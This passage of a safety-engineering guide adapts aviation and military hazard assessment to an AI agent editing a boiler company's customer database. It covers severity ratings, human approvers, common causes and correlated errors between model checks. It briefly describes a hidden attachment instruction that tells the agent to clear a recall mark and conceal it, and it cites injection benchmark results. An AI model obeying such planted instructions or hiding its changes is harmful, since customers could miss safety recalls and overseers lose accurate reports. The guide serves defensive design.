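| Serious injury, one death or financial ruin | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

Two or more deaths are always catastrophic, as in aviation. The boundary of 50 households matches the number of records that support staff can authorise the agent to change, and another company would choose a different boundary. The company's own losses, such as a fine, belong in a separate column. Otherwise, a failure that costs the company little could get a low rating even if it ruins a customer.

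The table also puts very different harms in the same class, such as a leak of 60,000 addresses and one serious injury. Reasonable people could object to that, but the company has to compare such harms whenever it decides which failure to work on first, and a written scale at least lets people see the comparison and dispute it.

### Four ratings under two deployments

With full write access, the agent changes records itself, and the database blocks only changes to payment details. Suppose the company also considers a read-only deployment. The agent could still search all 60,000 records and send messages, but the database would block any change it tried to make. A clerk would read the agent's proposals and enter the changes by hand, one record at a time.

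| Failure condition | Full write access | Read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive, erroneous output: the agent takes 40 households that ignored a recall letter for households that answered | Catastrophic | Catastrophic, unless the clerk can be relied on to notice |
| Plan, inadvertent activation: while correcting one phone number, the agent decides to reformat all 60,000 | Major | No safety effect |
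| Call tools, erroneous output: a command omits the customer number, and every household gets one family's address | Major | No safety effect |
| Communicate, inadvertent activation: the agent sends a customer's new address to a former partner | Hazardous | Hazardous |

The missing customer number damages every record in the database, but somebody would notice by the next working morning, when all the engineers arrived at the same house. The company could restore the addresses from a backup, though it would still have missed appointments and need to re-enter some changes. The loss affects many households but can be repaired, so the rating is major. If the company had sent out its invoices before anyone noticed, one family would have received thousands of other people's bills. The rating would then rise to hazardous, because the loss of privacy would be permanent.

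The recall error affects only 40 households, but their letters would stop and nothing in the company's routine would reveal it. A faulty gas boiler can kill everyone in a house, so this hard-to-notice error in 40 records is two classes more severe than the obvious one in 60,000. An analyst who rated failures by the number of records changed would wrongly rate the larger error as more severe.

Removing write access makes the phone number failure harmless. The clerk would have to retype 60,000 numbers to carry out the plan, and nobody would do that without asking why. The company doesn't need to trust the clerk's judgment, because the amount of work is enough of an obstacle.

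An agent needs only read access to disclose a customer's address. If the customer is hiding from a violent former partner, the disclosure could lead to her serious injury or death, and the company cannot take the disclosure back. A company that switches the agent to read-only access and considers it safe would miss this failure.

### When a person's response can lower a rating

The recall error has no settled rating under read-only access, because it depends on the clerk. Aviation has the same difficulty with pilots. Before an applicant can rely on a crew's response, the FAA asks for three checks:

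- The system really gives the signal, whatever the cause of the failure, the phase of flight and the conditions.
- The crew will recognise the signal.
- The crew can reasonably be expected to take the right action successfully and in time.

Applicants have to consult pilots, engineers and human factors specialists, and in complex situations they may need to confirm the answers in a simulator or in flight. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so an analyst cannot claim partial credit by writing that the pilot will catch the problem nine times out of ten. If the signal is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst can assume the crew responds correctly. If the crew cannot do what is necessary, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

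The signal also needs its own entry in the assessment. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition, rated major unless the applicant can show otherwise. Applicants must also assess false alarms.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people and showed how much can depend on an assumption about pilots. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, examined how Boeing had rated one function of the aircraft.

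The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It operated in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when the reading from either angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

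Boeing's functional hazard assessment considered inadvertent activation of MCAS, in which the system operates when it should not, up to the largest movement it could command. Boeing rated this failure condition major in normal flight. According to Boeing, pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel, the changed flight path or the heavier controls, and could return to level flight with the control column or the trim switches. If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes cutting off the electric trim. Boeing also assumed that pilots would act immediately, without needing exceptional skill or strength.

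Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but they did not simulate a cause of the malfunction, such as a faulty sensor. A false sensor reading would also have triggered a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The test pilots experienced none of these. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess the hazards again in a simulator and kept the same rating.

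On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stabilizer automatically moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each movement, though the last few only partly. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the difference between the sensors reached 59 degrees. The crew appear to have cut off the electric trim, as Boeing had expected crews to do, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling the nose up. The recorded data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

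The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. That captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, cut it off again when the problem returned, and landed safely. The expected procedure could therefore work, but even this crew didn't use it at once.

The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that the assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of several simultaneous alerts on the pilots. Its seven recommendations to the FAA include requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany such a failure, and developing better methods to test assumptions about how pilots respond. The investigations were still under way, so the Board relied on preliminary information about the accidents.

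The Board found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and it worried that other manufacturers had made similar ones. It did not say which class Boeing should have chosen, but a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could set off the whole sequence, because the FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition.

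### A person who approves an agent's actions

Many companies would rate an agent's failures as less severe because a person approves its actions. They can use the FAA's three checks to test whether the lower rating is justified, although applying the checks to an approver is an adaptation.

An approval request usually fails the check on the signal. It appears for every action, good or bad, whereas a cockpit warning appears because something is wrong. In the recall example, the clerk sees "mark these 40 households as answered" whether the agent has read the right tab of the spreadsheet or the wrong one. In the MCAS case, one false reading both moved the stabilizer and set off alerts that made the problem harder to diagnose. Similarly, one misreading here produces both the proposal and the explanation that the clerk relies on. An ordinary program could give a real signal by copying the tab's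 name and a few of its rows from the spreadsheet and showing them beside the proposal.

Next, the company has to test whether clerks recognise a bad request, for example by placing deliberately wrong proposals in the queue. The tests should include everything clerks see on a normal day, such as other urgent requests and the agent's confident explanation. A clerk who examines one proposal in a quiet room is in the same position as Boeing's test pilots. The FAA's concern about false alarms also applies here, because clerks will probably start approving requests without reading them if the company asks them to approve every corrected phone number.

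Even if the agent waits for an answer, staff may not have enough time to check its work. The boiler company receives about 200 tickets a day, and its staff are away from 6 pm on Friday until 8 am on Monday. If tickets arrive evenly, about 500 will be waiting on Monday morning. At two minutes each, one clerk would need around 17 hours to check them all. The scheduling system copies the addresses at 6 pm, so the clerk would have to hurry or miss the deadline.

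A person who only watches the agent and can press a stop button is in a worse position. The agent has ten seconds to obey a stop message, but a single command could change all 60,000 records before anyone finished reading about it. The company should give no credit for this kind of supervision unless something delays the command.

The recall error is still rated catastrophic in the read-only deployment if the clerk sees only the agent's list. If the program also displays the source and clerks reliably reject the planted errors, the rating can fall to "no safety effect", because the error only adds a few minutes of work. The display then needs its own row in the table, since the clerk would see only the agent's list if the display failed.

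### Severity and control in US military practice

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E takes human control into account differently. Engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software as they do for hardware, according to a passage of the standard quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools. They therefore consider how severe the result could be and how much control the software has. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation to defence engineers, lists the standard's five categories of control. The boiler company examples in the table below are an adaptation, because the standard is about software that controls hardware.

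| Control category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls equipment that affects safety, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a problem and step in safely | The agent clears recall marks by itself |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that requires immediate action | A separate program holds each cleared mark for a day and compares it with the customer's reply |
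| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The agent proposes a change, and a clerk and a separate program each check it against the customer's reply |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | The agent summarises recall progress for a monthly meeting |
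| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | The agent answers questions about opening hours |

Engineers identify a hazard and its severity, then decide which category the software belongs to. A matrix combines the severity and category into a criticality index, which determines the "level of rigor", meaning how much analysis and testing the software needs. An index of 1 requires the most. If the engineers complete this work, they use the results to reassess the risk. If they don't, Smith explains, the standard assigns the hazard a risk level based on the index.

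Under the FAA's method, a reliable crew response can change the severity rating. The military method records severity and control separately, so losing the recall marks would still be rated catastrophic even if a clerk and a separate program checked every change. The checks would affect only the amount of work required. Keeping the two separate is an advantage when assessing agents, because companies often change who supervises an agent and how closely. If the clerk's job is cut, the analyst can immediately see which ratings depended on it. A company that uses the FAA's method can get the same benefit by recording two severity ratings, one with the human response and one without.

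The categories fit agents that advise less well than agents that act. A clerk may rely entirely on the agent's list of households, with no second source and no need to act immediately. Category 2 covers information that requires immediate action, and category 3 requires independent safeguards, so neither fits well. It would be safer to treat such an agent as category 2, since the clerk would carry out its mistakes.

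GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the standard's amended edition of September 2023 as current. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a guide to defence purchasing, engineers must assess hazards including those of autonomy and artificial intelligence.

### A Navy trial with machine learning

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work for the US Navy, tried the military method on machine-learning functions. They invented a system in which two robots carry dangerous, valuable packages to the same person. A mission planner chooses the routes, and near the destination an image-recognition model identifies the recipient by side profile. Both packages have to arrive together because the recipient will not wait for the second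 one. They rated giving a package to the wrong person as catastrophic.

The researchers found no gaps in the first part of the method. An analyst assigns the severity, the control category and the criticality index the same way whether a function uses machine learning or ordinary code.

If a failure could be catastrophic and the software is in category 1 or 2, the index is 1, and engineers must analyse the code. One usual technique is to check whether the tests have exercised every condition that affects the program's decisions. A trained model has no such written conditions, so Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that this analysis would probably be impossible to complete. Trying every possible input instead would take too long, even for small systems.

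They therefore recommend giving the model less control. In category 3, the index for a catastrophic failure falls to 2, which does not require code analysis. They also add three columns to the hazard table. The first records which algorithm the function uses and whether it relies on approximate or incomplete data, which is their test for machine learning. The second records whether ordinary code could do the job. In the third, developers must justify the function's autonomy by explaining whether a person or conventional technology could check it. If neither can, they must document the model's weaknesses and the source of its training data.

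This is useful advice, but the trial is weak evidence that the method works for judging severity. The researchers decided in advance that a wrong delivery was catastrophic, so they did not have to work out a difficult rating. The system was fictional and unfinished, and they did not compare their ratings with another team's. Moving to category 3 also reduces the required analysis without making the model more reliable, so safety then has to come from the independent checks. Approval by a clerk who accepts whatever appears on the screen does not count as an independent check.

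The question about ordinary code is probably the most useful of the three for the boiler company. Customers could reply to a recall letter through a form that includes their customer number, and a short program could then mark the right record without interpreting anything. If the database also blocked the agent from changing the recall field, the agent could still misread a spreadsheet, but it could no longer stop the letters by itself.

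## Failures that strike several functions at once

The severity ratings so far assume that one function fails while the others keep working. Suppose a customer whose boiler is under a safety recall tells the boiler company that she lives at number 71, not 17. If the agent's command to the database fails, the agent reports the problem and the staff type in the number themselves. If the command works but the report never arrives, the number is correct anyway. Neither failure has a safety effect by itself. If both happen on the same ticket, nobody at the company knows the address is still wrong, the recall letter goes to number 17, and a family keeps using a boiler that could kill them.

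The FAA therefore asks analysts to examine each function together with the system's other functions and with related functions of other systems. Failure conditions that are minor or major separately can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. But analysts can't work through every combination, because the 40 rows in the boiler company's table make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most of these would require unrelated failures on the same ticket. The more likely combinations have a common cause, which is a single event or defect that produces several failures. It is quicker to list the possible common causes and work out which functions each would disable.

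### The single-failure rule

Aircraft designers must assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however unlikely the failure, and must ensure that the result is not catastrophic. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. If two hydraulic pumps draw power from the same supply, losing both counts as one failure. Designers must also ensure that no common cause can disable both a component and whatever is supposed to contain its failure.

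The FAA's examples of common causes include a lost power supply, leaking fluid, a failed sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes in the requirements. Engineers look for them in three ways. Particular risk analysis covers events such as a bird strike, zonal safety analysis covers equipment installed close together, and common mode analysis covers shared designs and shared errors in manufacture or maintenance. In an agent, the model's input text is a little like a physical zone, because instructions, tickets, records and old notes sit next to each other in it, and a fault in one can change how the model treats the rest.

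If the boiler company's agent misreads a ticket and then approves its own change, both failures come from the same model. The company cannot show that they are independent, so they would count as a single failure under the FAA's rule. This matters most for the recall error, in which the agent marks the wrong 40 households as having answered a letter. That error is catastrophic if the agent has full write access, so a second check by the same model could not make the design acceptable, however rarely that check failed. The company would need a safeguard outside the model, such as a database that blocks changes to the recall field.

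### Five shared causes

The next table gives one example of each cause and the failure conditions it would produce together. The examples are adaptations, and a different model update or document could affect other cells.

| Shared cause | Perceive | Plan | Call tools | Communicate | Check its own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model update:** the new version reads 3/11 as 11 March instead of 3 November | Erroneous output | Erroneous output | Erroneous output | Erroneous output | Erroneous output |
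| **Corrupted context:** the program cuts off the start of a long text, including the agent's standing instructions | Malfunction | Erroneous output | Inadvertent activation | Loss of function | Loss of function |
| **Misleading document:** an attachment contains a hidden instruction to clear a recall mark and not report it | Inadvertent activation | Inadvertent activation | Inadvertent activation | Loss of function | None, because the change matches the plan |
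| **Lost credential:** the agent's database password expires | Loss of function | None | Loss of function | None | Loss of function |
| **Provider outage:** the company that runs the model goes offline | Loss of function | Loss of function | Loss of function | Loss of function | Loss of function |

The expired password is the easiest of these failures to handle, because the agent can still tell the staff that it cannot reach the database, whereas in an outage it cannot report anything. The outage fulfills half of the stopping function, since no new command starts, but the staff don't learn what remains half done. The ordinary program around the model should therefore raise the alarm.

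The other three causes are harder to notice because the agent keeps working. After the model update, for example, the agent would put the wrong date in the plan, the database and the report, and its own check would pass because all three agree. The corrupted context has a different effect in nearly every column, so an engineer who examined each symptom separately might search for four or five different faults.

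A stolen password needs separate attention because the thief can change the database without using the agent, so every function in the table would appear to be working.

### How much a second check adds

A second check helps less the more often it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose the company runs two checks on every change and each misses 1 error in 100. If the checks are independent, both will miss the same error 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

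Now suppose that 10% of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous ticket. These misses always happen together, while the other 90% coincide only by chance. The joint rate is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

Two checks that share a weakness both miss about 1 error in 925, nearly eleven times the rate for two independent checks. The shared weakness causes almost all of these misses. Adding a third check with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about 1 in 1,000, whereas three independent checks would miss 1 error in a million.

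The 10% is an assumption, but researchers have measured something close to it for language models. They calculate the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors coincide only by chance and 1 if both models err on exactly the same questions. If each check misses a share *p* of errors and the correlation is *r*, the probability that both miss the same error is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

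With *p* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.1, this gives about 1 in 917. At low miss rates, the correlation has almost the same effect as the share of misses with a common cause, so the measured values can replace the assumed 10%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine provider families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. In a separate comparison, six models of similar accuracy had an average correlation of 0.42, while repeated answers from the best model had a correlation of 0.80.

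*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar values when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The table below shows the formula's results with these values for two checks that each miss 1 error in 100.

| Two checks | Correlation | Both miss the same error |
|---|---|---|
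| Independent | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% of misses shared (assumed) | about 0.1 | 1 in 925 |
| Kohli's least similar pair | 0.16 | 1 in 590 |
| Two different models, Kohli's average | 0.39 | 1 in 250 |
| Two different models of similar accuracy, Chen | 0.42 | 1 in 235 |
| The same model asked again, Chen | 0.80 | 1 in 125 |

With Chen's figure for different models, both checks fail together more than 40 times as often as independent checks would. A second model would still catch 57 of every 100 errors that the first one missed, compared with only about 20 if the same model were asked again.

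These are rough estimates because the models in both studies were wrong far more often than 1 time in 100. Kohli's judges disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of the questions in the main set. The correlation could well be different for a check that rarely fails, and neither study shows whether it would be higher or lower.

Some evidence suggests that rare failures can be just as closely related as common ones, at least in programs written to one specification. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, but used coding agents instead of programmers. They ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million inputs each, and the average version failed on 387. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed together, compared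 with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

### The same wrong answer

Another way to check a change is to have two models do the job separately and use an ordinary program to stop the change if their answers differ. An error then gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer.

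Language models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Combining Chen's correlation of 0.42 with the 60% gives an undetected error in about 1 job in 390. This estimate mixes results from two different tests, so it shows only the likely scale.

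Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but another good model is less likely to detect those that remain. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

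Confidence may not be a reliable warning either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models and found that both sides had high confidence in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was very small, with only 12 shared errors in one of the comparisons.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, but an agent has to produce its own answer. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model failed on the same 10 questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often several models would fail on the same ticket.

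Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli converts a panel of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

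### How one misread number spreads

A common cause disables several functions directly. In a cascade, one function's mistake spreads to the others, as it did with the misread recall spreadsheet. The FAA asks analysts to consider both. The next example is a cascade that starts with two swapped digits.

Customer 40718 writes that she has moved to 9 Park Road, but the agent misreads her number as 40178. It makes a sound plan to change one address on one record, which is within its limits. The command is valid and the database accepts it. The agent checks the record and finds that it matches the plan. It then accurately reports that it has changed the address on record 40178 to 9 Park Road.

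The misreading has caused three outward failures. Customer 40718 still has her old address on file, which is a loss of function that the company can repair. The household at 40178 has a new address on file it never asked for, which is an inadvertent activation. Its next invoice goes to 9 Park Road, so a stranger learns its private details, and the company cannot undo that disclosure. If its boiler is under recall, the safety letter goes to Park Road too, and the result could be catastrophic.

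Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "action amplification", meaning that a small error in reading or reasoning becomes an action with consequences outside the system. The customer might notice the wrong number if the agent only drafted a reply, but once the agent has changed the record, she would have to notice that something she expected had not happened. The article is a perspective piece, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is.

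Memory can make the cascade harder to stop. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an agent may later treat a stored note as established fact, which turns a temporary failure into a lasting one. For example, the agent might save a note that it has completed customer 40718's move to 9 Park Road. When she complains two weeks later that her letters still go to the old address, the agent finds the note and tells the staff that the matter is closed.

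Dividing the work among four agents, one for each main function, may not make it safer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. In one of their imaginary examples, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A second agent orders materials for the larger number, a third rearranges the factory, and a fourth books a fleet of trucks. The company loses millions even though each later agent does its job properly.

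Reid and colleagues describe two further problems that would weaken checks between such agents. One is monoculture collapse, where agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots. The other is conformity bias, where agents that see each other's conclusions tend to agree with them. A checking agent at the boiler company should therefore work from the customer's original ticket without seeing the first agent's account. This would reduce conformity bias, but two agents built on the same model might still misread the ticket in the same way.

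### What separation can do

The FAA mentions partitioning, separation and isolation as ways to establish independence, and warns that a single fail-safe technique is seldom enough. The boiler company has three main options, and each protects against different causes.

| Cause | Separate permissions | A check in ordinary code | A check by a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Limit the damage | Still works | Still works, unless its own model changes too |
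| Corrupted context | Limit the damage | Still works if it reads the original ticket | Still works if it receives its own copy |
| Misleading document | Limit the damage | Not affected by hidden instructions | May follow the same instruction |
| Lost credential | Keep the other functions working | Needs its own password | Needs its own password |
| Provider outage | No help | Still works | Still works if it runs elsewhere |
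| Misread customer number | No help, because the change is allowed | Catches the error if the ticket has a separate field for the number | Catches some of these errors |

With **separate permissions**, reading, changing and checking each have their own password, which gives access only to what that function needs. If the password for changes expires, the agent can still read records. If an attachment tricks the agent into trying to clear a recall mark, the database can block the change. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a similar division, in which the model only proposes actions and a separate system authorises them. But permissions cannot stop the agent from changing the wrong customer's address, because it has to be able to change any customer's address. The passwords could also fail together if they have the same expiry date or are stored in the same place.

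**Ordinary code** is the most independent of the three because it doesn't use a language model. A short program could compare the customer number on the web form with the number in the command and stop the change to record 40178. It would be less useful for emails, where somebody or something first has to find the number in the text. It also uses the same original data, so it would accept a wrong number that the customer typed.

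Programs written separately by coding agents may share faults. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, many versions made the same mistake, using a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contained them. Majority voting among groups of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, so voting did not remove the largest cluster of shared failures.

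**A different model** helps, but much less than its separate name suggests. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), models from different companies are trained on overlapping public data, are sometimes built from the same base model, and are evaluated on the same standard tests. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models still fail together if they all use the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted search index. A company may also reach all its models through the same service. Chen reached 67 models through OpenRouter, and a company that did the same could lose access to every model in a single outage.

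A person may be a more independent check on a model than another model would be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Neither figure compares people with models, so neither measures how often a clerk would share a model's mistake.

All these checks also rely on the company's specification, so a mistake in it could get past them all. The affected customers depend less on the specification. For example, whenever an address changes, an ordinary program could write to the customer using the contact details recorded before the change and ask them to call if they did not request it. The message should not include the new address, which may belong to somebody else. The household at 40178 could then object before its next invoice went to Park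 Road.

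## Setting acceptable rates and testing against them

The FAA expresses its limits on how often a failure may happen both in words and as an average probability per flight hour.

| Severity | FAA's term | Probability per flight hour | Expected occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | At least once in the life of each aeroplane |
| Major | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | Not on every aeroplane, but several times across a number of them |
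| Hazardous | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | A few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | Never in the life of all aeroplanes of the type |

These numbers date from the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, the British authorities of the 1960s assumed about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each one occurrence per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The FAA warns that its values are not goals for accident rates, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

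A company can't copy these hourly limits to an agent, because agents do very different amounts of work in an hour. One may handle eight tickets and another 800. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow either of them one hazardous failure in about 1,100 years of continuous work. That limit makes sense for a fleet of aircraft that flies millions of hours a year, but not for an agent working on one customer database.

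The FAA's numbers also apply only to "statistically controllable" causes, such as parts that fail at a known rate. For mistakes in requirements and design, the FAA relies on a disciplined development process. When a language model misreads an unusual ticket, the failure is closer to a design mistake than to a part wearing out. Giving the agent a failure rate still makes sense, but the rate depends on the tickets as well as the agent, so it can change when customers start sending different tickets, even if the agent stays the same.

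### From flight hours to tasks

If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight rather than per flight hour, so the applicant can't average the risk over all the hours in the air. Counting an agent's exposure in tasks adapts the same idea.

Suppose a large heating supplier has an agent that does 2,000 tasks a day, and the supplier can tolerate one particular hazardous failure condition once in ten years:

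2,000 × 365 × 10 = 7.3 million tasks

1 ÷ 7.3 million ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per task

The boiler company's agent handles only 200 tickets a day, so the same tolerance allows one failure in 730,000 tickets. The supplier's agent has to be ten times as reliable on each task to fail as rarely.

The ten years are the company's own choice, which it should be able to defend to the customers who would bear the harm. If the other classes keep aviation's factor of 100 between them, the targets for a single failure condition look like this:

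| Severity | How often the company tolerates it | Boiler company | Large supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | About every nine hours | 1 in 73 tickets | 1 in 730 tasks |
| Major | About every five weeks | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 73,000 |
| Hazardous | Every ten years | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 7.3 million |
| Catastrophic | Every 1,000 years | 1 in 73 million | 1 in 730 million |

The supplier's targets are close to the FAA's numbers, but only because it happens to have that many tasks.

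Each target covers one row of the hazard table. If ten rows are hazardous and each failure happens once in ten years, the company will have one hazardous failure a year on average. It may prefer to set a total rate for all hazardous failures and divide it among the rows, as the British did for Concorde. If the total is one hazardous failure in ten years, each of the ten rows is allowed one in a hundred years.

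The unit should also match the occasions on which the failure can happen. The agent can confuse the two tabs of a recall spreadsheet only when somebody sends it one. If it receives one a month, a target of one failure per 1,000 years means 1 in 12,000 spreadsheets rather than 1 in 73 million tickets.

### How many clean trials a target needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

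(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, for example, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

To show a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, the large supplier would need about 22 million clean trials. The boiler company would need 2.2 million for its own hazardous target. Each figure equals 30 years of that company's tickets, because a clean test has to be three times as long as the period the company tolerates between failures. If the large supplier's agent failed once during the test, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the supplier would need about 35 million trials in all. Nobody has that many realistic tickets, and either company would replace the model long before the test ended.

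A perfect result on a small test is much weaker evidence than it seems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 cases each from InjecAgent, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Ten of the models obeyed none of the hidden instructions. By the formula above, their true rate could still be as high as 6%, and the paper's slightly different formula gives 7%. If the boiler company received one ticket with hidden instructions a day, an agent with a 6% rate would obey about 22 a year.

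### Limiting the effect

Testing can't show the rate for severe conditions, so the design has to limit what a failure can do. In aviation, the FAA similarly accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can identify all of its states. In that case, developers must verify, among other things, that the design confines faults.

An independent safeguard makes the numbers much easier to reach. The supplier's target of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ is the product of two larger rates:

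1.4 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷

If the safeguard misses no more than 1 bad action in 1,000, the agent itself can be allowed to fail about once in 7,300 tasks. The supplier can demonstrate the first rate with 3,000 failure-free trials and the second with about 22,000, whereas testing the agent and safeguard together would take 22 million. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the safeguard doesn't share the agent's errors, so the safeguard can't be a second language model unless the company accounts for the correlation between the two.

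A safeguard can also stop working without anybody noticing. The FAA says one way to limit this is to keep the product of the safeguard's failure rate and the time a failure could go undetected at 1/1000 or less. If a checking program breaks once a year on average, the company has to check about every nine hours that it still works, for example by sending it a deliberately wrong command.

The single-failure rule still applies to catastrophic conditions, so the boiler company has to stop the agent from changing the recall field, whatever its tests show.

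### A test for each failure condition

The four failure conditions need different tests, because they happen on different occasions. The designs below are adaptations.

| Failure condition | What the tester sets up | What counts as a failure | Divide the failures by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Valid requests, including some that look suspicious | No result while one would still be useful | Valid requests |
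| Inadvertent activation | Tickets and quiet periods that call for nothing | Any result | Occasions that called for nothing |
| Erroneous output | Valid requests with known answers | A result that differs from the answer | Valid requests with known answers |
| Malfunction | Valid requests during delays and partial tool failures | A late, partial, repeated or endless result | Requests during which the tester caused a fault |

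To measure loss of function, the test needs requests that an overcautious agent might refuse, such as a real change of address in a badly spelt email from a new account. A test made up only of tidy web forms would miss these refusals.

Suitable tickets for testing inadvertent activation include a thank-you message, a request to change a neighbour's address, and a message with instructions in its attachment. The tester has to count these separately from ordinary requests. Ten unauthorised changes in 1,000 such tickets is a rate of 1%. Adding 9,000 ordinary requests to the total would lower the rate to 0.1% without making the agent any safer.

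To estimate how often the failure would occur in real work, the company can multiply the 1% by the share of such tickets in its mailbox. If 1 ticket in 500 calls for no action, that gives 1 failure in 50,000 tickets. This estimate is reasonable for innocent mistakes but not for attacks, since an attacker can send any number of tickets. The FAA usually assigns a probability of 1 to conditions that an aircraft is designed to meet, such as flying in cloud. The company should likewise assume that an attack will happen and judge the agent by the unadjusted 1%.

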